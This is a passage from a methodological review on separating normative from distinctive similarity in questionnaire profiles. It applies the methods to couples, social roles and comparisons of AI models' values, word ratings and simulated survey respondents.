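| 4 | 34 married couples, who kept diaries for 28 days | No significant effect on initial satisfaction; −0.46 and −0.47 for change |
| 5 | 91 pairs of managers and subordinates | −0.29 for managers, −0.30 for subordinates |

These effects are large, and controlling for positivity made them larger. In the first study, the simple correlations between distance and satisfaction ranged only from −0.29 to +0.13. The researchers attribute the increase to suppression, in which one variable hides the effect of another. Positive people tended to be further from their partners, because someone who gives extreme ratings leaves more room for a partner to differ. They were also more satisfied, which masked the negative link between distance and satisfaction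 in the simple correlations.

This confound is the reverse of the one Wood and Furr described, because these studies measured similarity by distance instead of correlation. Favourable profiles raise the correlation between two people, which exaggerates the benefits of similarity. In these studies they also increased the distance, which concealed those benefits. Researchers therefore cannot assume that correcting for the shared pattern will shrink an effect.

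Subtracting the norm would not have helped, because it leaves distances unchanged. Subtracting separate averages for men and women would change the distances, but only by the gap between those averages.

The size of these effects is open to doubt. The samples were small, and the researchers chose some features of their models after seeing how well they fitted the data, which they acknowledge can pick up chance patterns. The two studies that followed couples over time also gave different results on whether distance predicts couples' initial satisfaction or how it changes. In the fifth study, adding positivity to a simple regression for the subordinates' satisfaction strengthened the effect only slightly, from −0.12 to −0.18.

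It is also unclear what positivity measured. In a pilot study of 1,183 applicants to a college of health sciences, it correlated at 0.95 with the scatter of a person's ratings. When scatter is fixed and two people have similar elevation, a smaller distance between them means a higher raw correlation, which still contains the shared pattern. Brandstätter and colleagues report that positivity correlates closely with normativeness, so controlling for it probably removed much of that pattern, though perhaps not all of it. A clearer test would also include distinctive similarity.

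### The case for keeping the shared part

This correction may throw away real information, because people who describe themselves favourably may have good qualities. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) discusses evidence that such descriptions can be accurate and that correcting for desirability can make a questionnaire predict less well. In the pilot study by Brandstätter and colleagues, applicants with more positive profiles got better grades in their first semester, which suggests that their positivity was not only self-flattery.

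As further support, *A More Complete Picture* cites a study in which the more typical someone's profile was, the more others liked them and went on to interact with them. Another study separated normativeness from desirability and found that part of normativeness was reliable even with desirability removed. The researchers attributed this to differences in how well people know which traits are common and how well they use that knowledge when judging others.

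The objection is right that the shared part has predictive value, but that value comes from each person's own traits. If two kind people are happy together because each of them is kind, it is a mistake to attribute their happiness to similarity. That explanation would also wrongly predict that two unkind people would be happy together. The review advises analysing raw, normative and distinctive profiles separately, which keeps the predictive information and shows where it comes from.

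### An average profile and a desirability profile

Controlling for desirability requires a profile of how good people think it is to have each trait, which researchers obtain by asking them directly. An average profile instead records how people describe themselves. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reports both, along with how participants rated the average person.

| Trait | Average self-rating | Rating of the average person | Desirability |
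|---|---|---|---|
| Hard working | 5.71 | 4.44 | 6.54 |
| Easy going | 5.31 | 4.31 | 6.01 |
| Sociable | 4.31 | 4.99 | 6.25 |
| Lazy | 2.59 | 3.56 | 1.64 |
| Cold | 2.54 | 3.13 | 1.60 |

Participants considered it more desirable to be sociable than easy going, but they rated themselves a full point less sociable than easy going. They also thought the average person was more sociable than they were. The normative profile is the first column, which averages participants' ratings of themselves, not their beliefs about the average person.

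Average and desirability profiles usually correlate highly, but the correlation depends heavily on the choice of traits. Across the study's ten competence and effort traits, half of them good and half bad, the average self-ratings and the desirability ratings correlate at 0.99. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the good traits and the bad ones. Across the five favourable sociability traits, the correlation is only 0.11, though five traits are too few for a precise figure. Value questionnaires consist mostly of things that people consider at least somewhat good, so their average and desirability profiles may differ more than those of personality adjectives.

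How researchers measure desirability also matters. *Social desirability in personality inventories* measured it by how strongly people who tend to present themselves favourably endorse an item. Items' average ratings correlated only 0.31 to 0.50 with three versions of this measure.

A researcher should remove the average profile to find out whether two respondents share what sets them apart from others, and the desirability profile to find out whether they agree beyond both giving attractive answers. If the outcome is a judgement of how good something is, such as satisfaction or liking, it makes sense to include both profiles, because positive people may give positive answers about everything. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of how people judge attractive strangers, separated the two for this reason, since a judge can match the average profile by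 knowing what people are like or just by being generous.

Researchers should use regression to remove the effect of desirability. Subtraction works for an average profile because it uses the same scale as the respondent's answers, but a desirability rating measures something different. Subtracting a desirability rating of 6.54 from a self-rating of 5.71 for hard work would make a fairly hard-working person look deficient. If the average and desirability profiles correlate at 0.99, even regression can't reliably separate their effects, and the researcher needs a broader set of items.

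### Relating similarity to an outcome

The problem extends well beyond couples. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) describe a family of theories in which a match between two things predicts a result, such as a match between a supervisor's and an employee's personality predicting job performance. Testing any of these theories requires an analysis that separates the match from the two things being matched.

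*A comparison of mean partialing and dual hypothesis testing* recommends testing both whether raw similarity exceeds zero and whether it exceeds the level expected by chance, given the typical distribution of answers. In two samples, this led to more cautious conclusions than subtracting the average. The approach helps check whether couples are more alike than strangers, but it does not remove the confound from the correlation between similarity and satisfaction. Subtracting the same chance figure from every couple's similarity leaves that correlation unchanged.

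A study that relates similarity to an outcome should therefore include the normativeness of both respondents alongside their distinctive similarity. In its simplest form, the regression is

outcome = c + β₁nA + β₂nB + β₃q + error

where nA and nB are the two normativeness correlations, q is the distinctive similarity and c is a constant. Only β₃ concerns similarity in what sets the respondents apart. It is best to calculate q after regressing out the norm, since subtraction can leave two people who both give muted ratings looking distinctively alike. If a study uses distances, it should instead include each respondent's own scores on the items.

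The same rule applies when studying whether people are more satisfied with an AI model whose values resemble theirs. Most models have typical values, so the users with the highest raw similarity to a model will mostly have typical values too. If those users tend to be more satisfied with everything, raw similarity will predict satisfaction with the model even if sharing its values has no effect on satisfaction.

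## Choosing whose average to remove

A distinctive profile depends on the reference group as well as on the respondent. Suppose that people rate power 2.4 on average, AI models in general rate it 1.8, and one developer's models rate it 2.0. A model from that developer that rates power 2.1 is 0.3 below the average for people, 0.3 above the average for AI models and 0.1 above the average for the developer's models. All three differences are correct, but they measure different things, and so do the correlations that a researcher computes from them.

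### Four reference groups

| Reference group | What remains after removing its average | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A human population | Whatever AI models share against people, plus differences among models | Do two models depart from people in the same way? |
| All tested AI models | Differences among models | Are two models more alike than other pairs of models? |
| One developer's models | Differences among siblings | What sets one release apart from the developer's others? |
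| Models before assistant training | Changes that came with the training, plus older differences among models | Did training move two models in the same direction? |

The first two rows can give very different results for the same two models, and both can be correct. A model's difference from the human average is the sum of g, the average model's difference from the human average, and e, the model's own difference from the average model. Suppose g and e have variances G and E, and the two models' e parts are unrelated to each other and to g. If the human average is removed, the models' distinctive similarity is G / (G + E), which is 0.5 when G and E are equal. If the models' own average is removed instead, g disappears and the similarity drops to about zero.

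The human and AI averages can differ a lot. In *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), ten open-weight models rated words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how moral each word is. Their ratings correlated at only 0.48 to 0.67 with published human ratings. The difference seems smaller for values, where the average of ten models in Huang and colleagues' study correlated at 0.91 with the human average. Even so, 17% of the variance in one average is unrelated to the other.

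"Human" is also too vague as a description of a reference group. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six open-weight models with 1,282 Norwegians on a questionnaire about what matters in moral judgements. Some of the ways the models as a group differ from Norwegians might also be true of people in Brazil or Japan. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, lists many names for the people behind a norm, including "comparison group", "norm population" and "standardization population", but readers need to know who the people were whichever name is used.

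If six of ten tested AI models come from one developer, the average mostly describes that developer's models, which will look typical for that reason alone. Averaging within each developer first, and then across developers, avoids this. The mix of models also affects other measures of agreement. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan found that excess agreement among OpenAI's models fell to the level of noise when the baseline included only those models, and reappeared as they added more diverse models.

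It is hard to get a usable profile from base models (models before assistant training), although they seem the natural reference group for finding out what that training does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time in every set of questions. They concluded that such answers do not show values. An average of these answers would mostly reflect the order of the options, and subtracting it from the profiles of two assistants would put the same artefact into both results.

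Even a good base-model average might remove more than a researcher wants. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a base model on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these taught it the format of a metaphor without using any of the test topics. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt or language, the trained model favoured one image for each topic. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and did not adopt the sandwich comparison. The researchers argue that these preferences already exist in base models and that training brings them out. If the same is true of values, removing a base-model average would remove part of what assistants share and leave only what training added.

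There is some evidence that values behave differently. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration through training. The stances were largely set in the first stage, when a model learns from example answers, and they varied with the examples used. Later training on preferences changed them little. A researcher studying that later training could therefore use models that have finished only the first stage as the reference group. These models answer questions in the required format, so their average is much easier to measure.

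### When the models supply their own average

The easiest average to obtain is the mean of the models in the study. In a small group, subtracting this mean makes most pairs of models look slightly opposed, whatever they answered.

Take N models and subtract the mean of all N from each. On every item the N deviations add up to zero, as deviations from a mean always do, so the sum of the N distinctive profiles has a variance of zero. The variance of a sum equals the N separate variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted once in each direction. If every distinctive profile has variance V and the average correlation between pairs is q̄, then

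0 = N × V + N × (N − 1) × V × q̄

and therefore

q̄ = −1 / (N − 1)

With ten models, the distinctive similarities average −0.11. If the variances differ, the average correlation is only approximately −1 / (N − 1), but the variances and covariances must still cancel. *Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures* (1994) derives the same expression for questionnaires on which every respondent's scores must add up to the same total.

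The derivation doesn't depend on what the models answered, so the average distinctive similarity is −0.11 for ten nearly identical models and for ten models with nothing in common. Suppose a new generation of models has the same average profile as the old one, but each model deviates from it half as much. The new models are closer together, but every distinctive similarity stays the same, because halving a profile does not change its correlations. Distinctive similarity against the group's own average therefore cannot show that the group as a whole has converged.

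It can still show which pairs are more alike than others, provided the researcher compares them with −1 / (N − 1) and not with zero. Suppose ten models come from five developers, two from each, and the two models from each developer have a distinctive similarity of 0.5. The other 40 pairs must then average about −0.19 as a matter of arithmetic, so that figure doesn't mean that models from different developers hold opposed values.

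Leaving a model out of its own norm does not solve the problem. The difference between a model and the mean of the other N − 1 models is exactly N / (N − 1) times its difference from the mean of all N, so every distinctive profile becomes slightly larger and every correlation stays the same.

Leaving the model out of the average does help when measuring normativeness. Ten models with unrelated profiles would each correlate at about 1/√10, or 0.32, with an average that includes them. *Normativity vs. uniqueness*, a study of brain activity while 111 people thought about others they knew, compared one participant's image of a person with the average image of other people, and left every participant's image of that person out of the average. The equivalent in a study of AI models is to leave out all versions of the model, since including a near-copy inflates normativeness almost as much as including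 the model itself.

Another option is to leave out both members of the pair under comparison. This reverses the sign of the problem. The average of the other N − 2 models equals the true norm plus an error, which is the average of their own distinctive deviations. If those deviations are independent and each model's have variance D, the error has variance D / (N − 2). The researcher subtracts the same error from both members of the pair, which adds D / (N − 2) to their covariance and to each of their variances. Two independent models then have a distinctive similarity of

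[D / (N − 2)] / [D + D / (N − 2)] = 1 / (N − 1)

| Models in the study | Expected similarity, pair included in the norm | Expected similarity, pair left out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| 20 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 50 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

With ten models, choosing between these two procedures changes the result for independent models by 0.22. Neither procedure can reveal convergence of the whole group, because a pattern that all the models share is also in the average of the remaining models, so removing that average removes the pattern too.

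A human norm from a small sample has a similar error, which can be serious because people vary more than models do. Suppose the human variance around the norm is ten times the models' variance. With a norm from 50 people, two models that have nothing in common beyond the true human average would have a distinctive similarity of about 0.17. With 1,282 people, as in the Norwegian sample, the figure falls to 0.01.

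### Testing whether the whole group is alike

To support a claim that AI models have similar values, a researcher needs a measure that does not have a fixed average. One such measure is the ratio of the variance among models to the variance among people. The researcher subtracts each respondent's own average from their answers, calculates the variance across models on each item, averages these variances over the items, and does the same for a human sample. If the standard deviation is typically 0.4 scale points among models and 1.2 among people, the models have one ninth of the human variance.

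The comparison group should consist of individuals, because national averages differ much less than individuals do. Ten models might look diverse beside ten national averages but nearly identical beside ten people. The choice of population also matters, since students from one university will usually vary less than a national sample. As Jo and colleagues point out, using a human baseline commits the researcher to a particular population and idea of human diversity.

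Both groups must also answer the same items under comparable conditions. If a researcher averages each model's answers over fifty runs but asks each person only once, random variation will widen the spread among people but barely affect the spread among models. Showing that models have converged also requires data from at least two generations, because a small spread within one generation shows only that its models are similar.

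Subtracting an external norm, such as a human average, also removes the constraint that the models' deviations sum to zero. Their distinctive similarities can then average 0.6 or 0.9 if all the models depart from people in the same direction. The size of the departure is still worth reporting, because the similarity can be high even when the departure is small. For example, if G is 0.02 and E is 0.005, the distinctive similarity is 0.8, but the models' shared departure from people has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points.

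### Subtracting the norm or regressing it out

After choosing an average, the researcher still has to choose how to remove it. Subtraction assumes that every respondent follows the norm to the same degree. Regression instead estimates a slope for each respondent:

score = c + k × norm + e

Here c is a constant, k is the slope and e is the residual, which serves as the distinctive profile. If k = 1, the respondent's gaps between popular and unpopular values are the same size as the norm's, and if k = 1.5, they are 50% larger.

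Suppose two models both have a slope of 1.5 on the norm and are otherwise unrelated. Let the norm have a variance S of 9 and each residual a variance D of 1. Subtracting the norm leaves half of it in both models. This leftover has a variance of 0.5² × 9, or 2.25, which adds to the covariance and to both variances. The distinctive similarity is therefore 2.25 / (2.25 + 1), or 0.69. Regression removes the norm completely and gives the correct similarity of zero.

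The error grows quickly with the slope:

| Slope of both models | Distinctive similarity after subtraction | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Two models that both shrink the norm by half also come out at 0.69. If one exaggerates it by half and the other shrinks it by half, they come out at −0.69 and look like opposites. Slopes above 1 matter in practice because some published AI profiles exaggerate the human pattern.

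Flat answers are the extreme case. In the Norwegian study, three of the six models did not properly engage with the questionnaire and gave flat or middling answers. Andersen and Dichas warn that such answers can look close to human on average even when they don't reflect the content of the items. A completely flat profile has a slope of zero, so subtracting the norm leaves an inverted copy of the norm. Two models that ignored the questionnaire would then have a distinctive similarity of nearly 1. Researchers should check that models respond to the content of the items before computing anything from their answers.

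Regression discards any similarity in the models' slopes, which the researcher may want to count. But a high slope can also come from a habit of using the ends of the scale. It is safest to report the slopes alongside the similarity of the residuals, so that readers can see any exaggeration of the average pattern without mistaking it for agreement on particular values. With only ten values, the fitted slope will also absorb a little of the distinctive pattern by chance.

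The slope is less informative when the norm is the models' own average. The slopes then average exactly 1, so if some models exaggerate the norm, others must mute it. Only an external norm can show that all the models exaggerate. The −1 / (N − 1) result also applies to regression, because the residuals still add up to zero on every item.

*Assessment of similarity and self-other agreement in dyadic relationships* (Rogers, Wood and Furr, 2018), a guide to methods for studying pairs of people, uses an example data set to show how results can differ between techniques. For AI models, running both subtraction and regression takes almost no extra work, and a large difference between the two results is a sign that the regression slopes should be examined.

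### Separate averages for different groups

One average for a whole sample is sometimes too coarse. Allik and colleagues used separate averages for men and women in all four of their samples, and in the Czech and Estonian samples they also separated people under 30 from older people. They standardised self-descriptions separately from descriptions by others, because the two can have different averages.

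The average correlation between the two descriptions of a person fell from 0.57 to 0.41. That drop reflects the whole procedure, which also divided each trait by its standard deviation. Agreement rose in 15% to 22% of pairs, depending on the country. This can happen when one description is much more typical than the other but both differ from the average in similar ways. For example, two descriptions with normativeness correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 and a distinctive similarity of 0.8 have a raw correlation of only 0.52.

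A researcher could use separate averages for AI models by size, year of release or language of the prompt. As with sex and age, each separation removes a difference that might have been of interest. With a separate average for each year, the analysis can no longer show that newer models differ from older ones. The groups also become small. The smallest group in Allik and colleagues' study was 75 Flemish men, for whom the forced average correlation between people is about −0.01. If ten models come from five developers, two from each, a separate average for each developer forces the distinctive similarity between its two models to −1.

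### The assistant as a role

People's answers also depend on their role. Brandstätter and colleagues note that researchers commonly recommend separate averages for leaders and followers. Buchtel, Ma and Guan (2019) treated the roles themselves as the respondents in *Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles*. They asked 401 Americans and 392 Chinese people how each of two people sharing a restaurant table ought to behave. The pairs included a grandfather and his grandson, and a boss and a secretary from another department.

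The researchers sorted the answers into 71 kinds of behaviour and built a profile for each of six roles, which combined close or distant relationships with high, equal or low status. For each country, they then subtracted the average of the six roles.

Buchtel and colleagues remark that the Chinese average may not represent a "normal" person at all, because it combines such different roles. Its most common behaviour, at 12%, was minimal interaction, such as a nod and a greeting, which made up more than 20% of the answers for each of the distant roles and none of the answers for older relatives. The average also included putting food on the other person's plate and showing care through advice and reminders. The American average was more coherent, with small talk, respect and politeness near the top.

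Their results also illustrate the small-group problem. Before subtraction, the average profile for close roles correlated with the average profile for distant roles at −0.17 in China and +0.30 in the United States, a statistically significant difference. After subtraction, the correlations between a close role and a distant role averaged −0.43 in China and −0.42 in the United States, which are almost the same. When the average of six profiles is subtracted from each of them, the distinctive similarities should average about −0.20 in any country. The published correlations average −0.11 for China and −0.14 for the United States, compared with 0.19 and 0.41 before subtraction. Subtraction made it easier to see which roles resembled each other, but it hid how much the roles in each country had in common.

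An AI model that gets no other instructions answers in the role of an assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this default assistant as one of the personas a model can adopt. Before further training, the assistants in its four model families gave more weight to harm and fairness than to authority and purity. People who fill in the same questionnaire answer as themselves, so comparing them with the assistants mixes the difference between people and machines with the difference between answering as oneself and answering in a role. A human help-desk worker who answered on behalf of the help desk would probably also play down power and pleasure.

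The role may account for much of the gap. Andersen and Dichas instructed the models to answer as a Nordic respondent, without telling them how Norwegians had answered. This brought the models that engaged with the questionnaire 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average, measured by a squared distance that accounts for how the scores vary and correlate. This result calls for some caution because the instruction also made at least one model engage when it hadn't before. The effect may also be specific to questionnaires. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that demographic personas shifted models' questionnaire answers in human-like ways but had no such effect on how likely the models were to give particular replies to everyday queries.

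One of two practical ways to give the assistant role its own norm is to ask every model to answer as an assistant, a friend, a teacher and so on, and subtract a separate average for each role. If two models still resemble each other in all the roles, their similarity goes beyond a shared idea of how an assistant should answer. But each average comes from the models themselves, so the −1 / (N − 1) result still applies within every role.

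The other way is to ask people to fill in the questionnaire as they think a good assistant should. Their average is an external norm on the same scale as the models' answers. Subtracting it would show whether models have anything in common beyond what people expect of the job. Subtracting an ordinary human average or an average of models can't show this. But people in different countries may expect different things of an assistant, just as they did of a grandson.

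### How the items shape the norm

Changing the set of items can change both the shape and the strength of a normative profile. Suppose ten items have a norm with a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.5, and each model's distinctive deviations also have a variance of 0.5. Two unrelated models then have a raw correlation of 0.50. If we add ten items about cruelty that every respondent rates at 1, the variance of the norm rises to 3.3, that of the deviations falls to 0.25, and the raw correlation becomes 0.93. The distinctive similarity stays at zero because respondents don't differ on the new items.

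Researchers can also remove much of the consensus through their choice of questions. Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether training moved models towards one group's opinions or another's, so they kept only survey questions on which the majorities of the two groups gave different answers. This selection suits their purpose, but raw correlations on these questions are weak evidence of how similar two models would look on an ordinary questionnaire.

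Researchers also have to decide whether to keep rare answers. Buchtel and colleagues dropped behaviours that hardly anyone in a country mentioned, leaving 56 of the 71 for China and 61 for the United States. But they kept behaviours that were rare in one role and common in another, reasoning that avoiding the wrong behaviour can matter as much as choosing the right one. The same reasoning applies to values that nearly all models reject. An item is worth keeping if some respondents in the comparison might answer it differently.

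How much models differ once the norm is removed depends on the type of item. In Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, the share of variance that came from how individual models rated particular words ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. Researchers could therefore conclude that models barely differ or that they differ a great deal, depending on which of these ratings they used.

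The norm has to come from the same items, in the same format, as the profiles. Song and colleagues measured the values of eight models with the PVQ-40 questionnaire and also from the probability that each model assigned to various replies to real users' queries. In all eight, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the questionnaire. If a researcher subtracted a questionnaire norm from profiles based on the replies, every model would seem to value power unusually highly and hedonism unusually little, but only because the instrument had changed.

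## Fitting one model to all respondents at once

Comparing ten AI models in pairs gives 45 correlations, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence because each model's profile enters nine of them. One model with erratic answers can lower all nine. Researchers usually average a model's runs before correlating, so the correlations alone don't show whether a low value comes from models having different values or from random variation between runs.

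A crossed random-effects model works with the individual answers instead. "Crossed" means that every respondent answers every item. The model adds a fifth part to the four-part sum used earlier:

score = m + a + b + d + e

The grand mean m, the item average a and the respondent's level b are the same as before. The distinctive deviation d now covers only the part that recurs each time the respondent answers that item, and e is noise that changes from run to run. "Random-effects" means that the analysis treats a, b, d and e as draws from four bell curves and estimates each curve's variance. The variance of d is the idiosyncrasy, the extent to which respondents rate particular items in their own way.

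If a, d and e have variances S, D and E, the profiles from single runs of two models correlate on average at about S / (S + D + E). With S = 2, D = 0.5 and E = 1.5, that is 0.5. Noise accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points of variance that lower this correlation, so it overstates the differences between the models. If each model's profile were averaged over many runs, the correlation would be about 0.8.

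Idiosyncrasy also reflects convergence of the whole group, which distinctive similarity does not detect. If every AI model's deviations halve, idiosyncrasy falls to a quarter of its previous value. The basic random-effects model, however, treats each respondent's deviations as unrelated to everyone else's, so pairwise distinctive similarity is still needed to find which AI models resemble each other.

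### Cronbach's four components

This way of splitting answers grew out of research on how well people judge each other. In a typical study from the early 1950s, a judge filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person would. Researchers added up the errors and treated the total as a measure of empathy. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded his well-known 1955 article, Cronbach (1954) showed that the total squared error is a sum of four components, which match the four parts of a score.

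| Component | What the judge has to get right | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The average of everybody's answers | m |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers overall | b |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items people in general rate higher | a |
| Differential accuracy | Which people rate a given item higher than expected | d |

Only the last component requires the judge to know how a particular person's pattern differs from the average. Cronbach warned that researchers who used the total risked giving psychological explanations for mathematical artefacts. In one study, group leaders were better than other members at predicting what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders might simply have used the right part of the percentage scale more often.

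Cronbach also worked out how much a judge's predictions should vary from person to person. Suppose people's true scores on an item have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's predictions correlate with them at 0.4. If the predictions have the right average and a standard deviation of s, the mean squared error is 1 + s² − 0.8s. The error is 1.20 if the predictions vary as much as the true scores (s = 1), 1.00 if the judge predicts the average for everybody (s = 0), and lowest, at 0.84, if s equals the correlation of 0.4. Cronbach concluded that teachers who know little about their pupils' individual patterns should probably teach them all in the way that suits the typical pupil.

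### The Social Accuracy Model

Kenny's Social Relations Model splits one person's rating of another into the group average and three effects. In his example, Kim rates Khloé. The perceiver effect is how highly Kim rates everybody, the target effect is how highly everybody rates Khloé, and the relationship effect is what remains of Kim's rating of Khloé after subtracting the group average and the other two effects.

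In 2010 Jeremy Biesanz combined this approach with Cronbach's in the Social Accuracy Model. For a perceiver p who rates a target t on item i, its equation is

rating = β₀ + β₁ × normᵢ + β₂ × distinctiveₜᵢ + error

Here, norm is the average of all the targets' self-descriptions, and distinctive is the target's own self-description minus that average. The normative slope β₁ measures how closely the ratings follow the average, and the distinctive slope β₂ measures how closely they follow the target's departures from it. If β₂ is 0.2, a target who is one point above the norm on an item gets a rating 0.2 points higher than the norm alone would predict.

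Each slope has its own perceiver, target and pair effects:

β₂ = average slope + perceiver effect + target effect + pair effect

One analysis can therefore show how well people judge each other on average, who judges well and who is easy to judge.

In this invented example, three AI models predict how one person would answer a value questionnaire. The norm is the same as in the earlier five-value example.

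| | Norm | Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Achievement | 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Power | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Normative slope | | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Distinctive slope | | | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Raw correlation with the person | | | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

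The raw correlations for Model 1 and Model 3 differ by only about 0.01, even though Model 1 captures nothing about this person beyond what is typical and Model 3 captures every departure from the norm at full size.

Real first impressions are mostly normative. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* analysed 2,851 pairs of students who rated each other after talking for two or three minutes. The normative slope was 0.82 (usual range 0.75 to 0.96) and the distinctive slope was 0.09 (usual range 0.07 to 0.21). For each point by which a student found someone more attractive than others did, the normative slope rose by 0.11 and the distinctive slope fell by 0.01. After the researchers added a desirability profile as a third predictor, attractiveness was associated with more flattering ratings but no longer with more typical ones.

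Normative slopes from different papers aren't always comparable. In *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive*, Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) had observers judge people's motives. In their first study, the slope for a person's self-reported motives was 0.45, and it fell to 0.31 when they added the norm, which had a slope of 0.41. They didn't subtract the norm from the self-reports, which already contain it. Subtracting it would have left the distinctive slope at 0.31 but raised the normative slope to the sum of the two, about 0.72, which is comparable with the 0.82 above.

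A researcher can also use the equation without any judging. It could predict a model's answers to scenarios from the norm and the model's distinctive profile on a questionnaire. The distinctive slope would then show how much the model's differences from the norm on the questionnaire carry over to the scenarios.

### When AI models simulate people

The Social Accuracy Model applies most directly when an AI model plays a particular person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the answers that 1,000 people gave to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Seven AI models answered the same questions, first with no information about a person and then with a short profile of each person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

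The profiles raised the average correlation between simulated and real answers for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27, and lowered it slightly for the other two. To see where the gains came from, the researchers calculated each demographic group's median answers and counted how often a simulated person was closer to those medians than the real person was. Another real member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 28% to 83%, with GPT-5.1 at 81%.

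The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to estimate the rates expected by chance. The five models that had become more accurate exceeded these chance rates on all six demographic attributes. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with group stereotypes.

However, the simulated people lack individuality only by comparison with real people. Without profiles, all 1,000 came from an identical prompt, so nothing distinguished them in the first place. Cronbach's result also makes the pattern less surprising. A model given six facts about someone minimizes its squared error by predicting the average answers of people who share those facts. This is a sensible way to guess one person's answers, but if the simulated people stand in for a survey sample, they will disagree with each other too little.

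A low rate isn't proof of individuality either, since random answers are also far from the group's medians. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 28% rate, behaved much like random noise. The study's most hopeful result is ambiguous for the same reason. When invented conversations about careers or investments replaced the profiles, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, but most models' correlations with the real people fell too. GPT-5.1's fell from 0.61 to 0.54 with career conversations and to 0.57 with investment ones. In a check with 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested moved significantly further from the group averages, but that doesn't mean they moved closer to the individuals.

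An extended version of the equation would separate these possibilities:

simulated answer = c + β₁ × norm + β₂ × (group − norm) + β₃ × (person − group) + error

If β₂ is above 1, the model exaggerates differences between groups, and if β₃ is above 0, it captures something about the individual beyond the group. Random answers would increase the distance from the group but leave β₃ at about zero.

### Ten models and 107,083 words

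When AI models answer for themselves, the five-part sum is enough. Kriegmair and Wulff fitted it to ratings of 107,083 words by ten open-weight models. The models came from eight developers and had between 14 billion and 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model rated every word five times on each of 14 scales taken from published studies of people. Psychologists call such sets of ratings "norms", but this report calls them "scales" to avoid confusion with the normative profile. There were about 5.4 million usable ratings per scale and 74.9 million in all.

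| Source of variance | Average share across the 14 scales |
|---|---|
| Consensus about the words (a) | 32.1% |
| Idiosyncrasy (d) | 16.9% |
| General rating level (b) and noise (e) together | 51.0% |

Idiosyncrasy makes up about a third of what remains after removing rating levels and noise. On a scale with exactly these shares, two models' profiles would correlate at about 0.66 once the researcher averaged away the noise.

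Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for gender association. It was 22.6% for how exciting or calming a word is and averaged 14.3% across five scales about the senses. Positivity is probably the scale closest to a judgement of good and bad, and the models mostly agreed on it.

The models' general rating levels differed especially widely on the morality scale, the only one of the 14 scales that asked for agreement. It asked how far the model agreed that it related a word to morality, rules or anything else that governs its behaviour. A researcher who compared only the averages might call the models with higher ratings more moralistic, but they may just agree more readily with statements.

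To check that the method hadn't produced the idiosyncrasy, Kriegmair and Wulff generated 100 sets of artificial ratings for each scale, with the same consensus, rating levels and noise as the real ratings but no idiosyncrasy. They fitted the full model to each set. The estimated idiosyncrasy share never exceeded 0.033%, far below even the 4.8% for positivity.

This test rules out chance but not every response habit. The statistical model removes an AI model's habit of giving high ratings, but not of using the ends of the scale. Using the ends stretches the consensus pattern, and the analysis counts the resulting deviations as idiosyncrasy. If the amount of stretching varied between AI models with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would add 0.09 times the consensus variance to the idiosyncratic part, or about 3% of the total variance at the average shares. Giving each AI model its own slope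 on the consensus pattern, as the Social Accuracy Model does, would separate out this contribution.

Another of their analyses suggests that stretching a shared pattern doesn't fully explain the deviations. They predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then made the same prediction from other models' deviations. For all ten models, the model's own deviations were the better predictor, explaining on average 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance. If the deviations came only from stretching, other models' deviations would have predicted about as well. With the raw ratings, which still include the consensus, the ratios were only 1.16 to 1.49. These ratios show that the patterns belong to particular models, but not how much variance the predictions explain, since explaining 2% of the variance instead of 1% also gives a ratio of 2.

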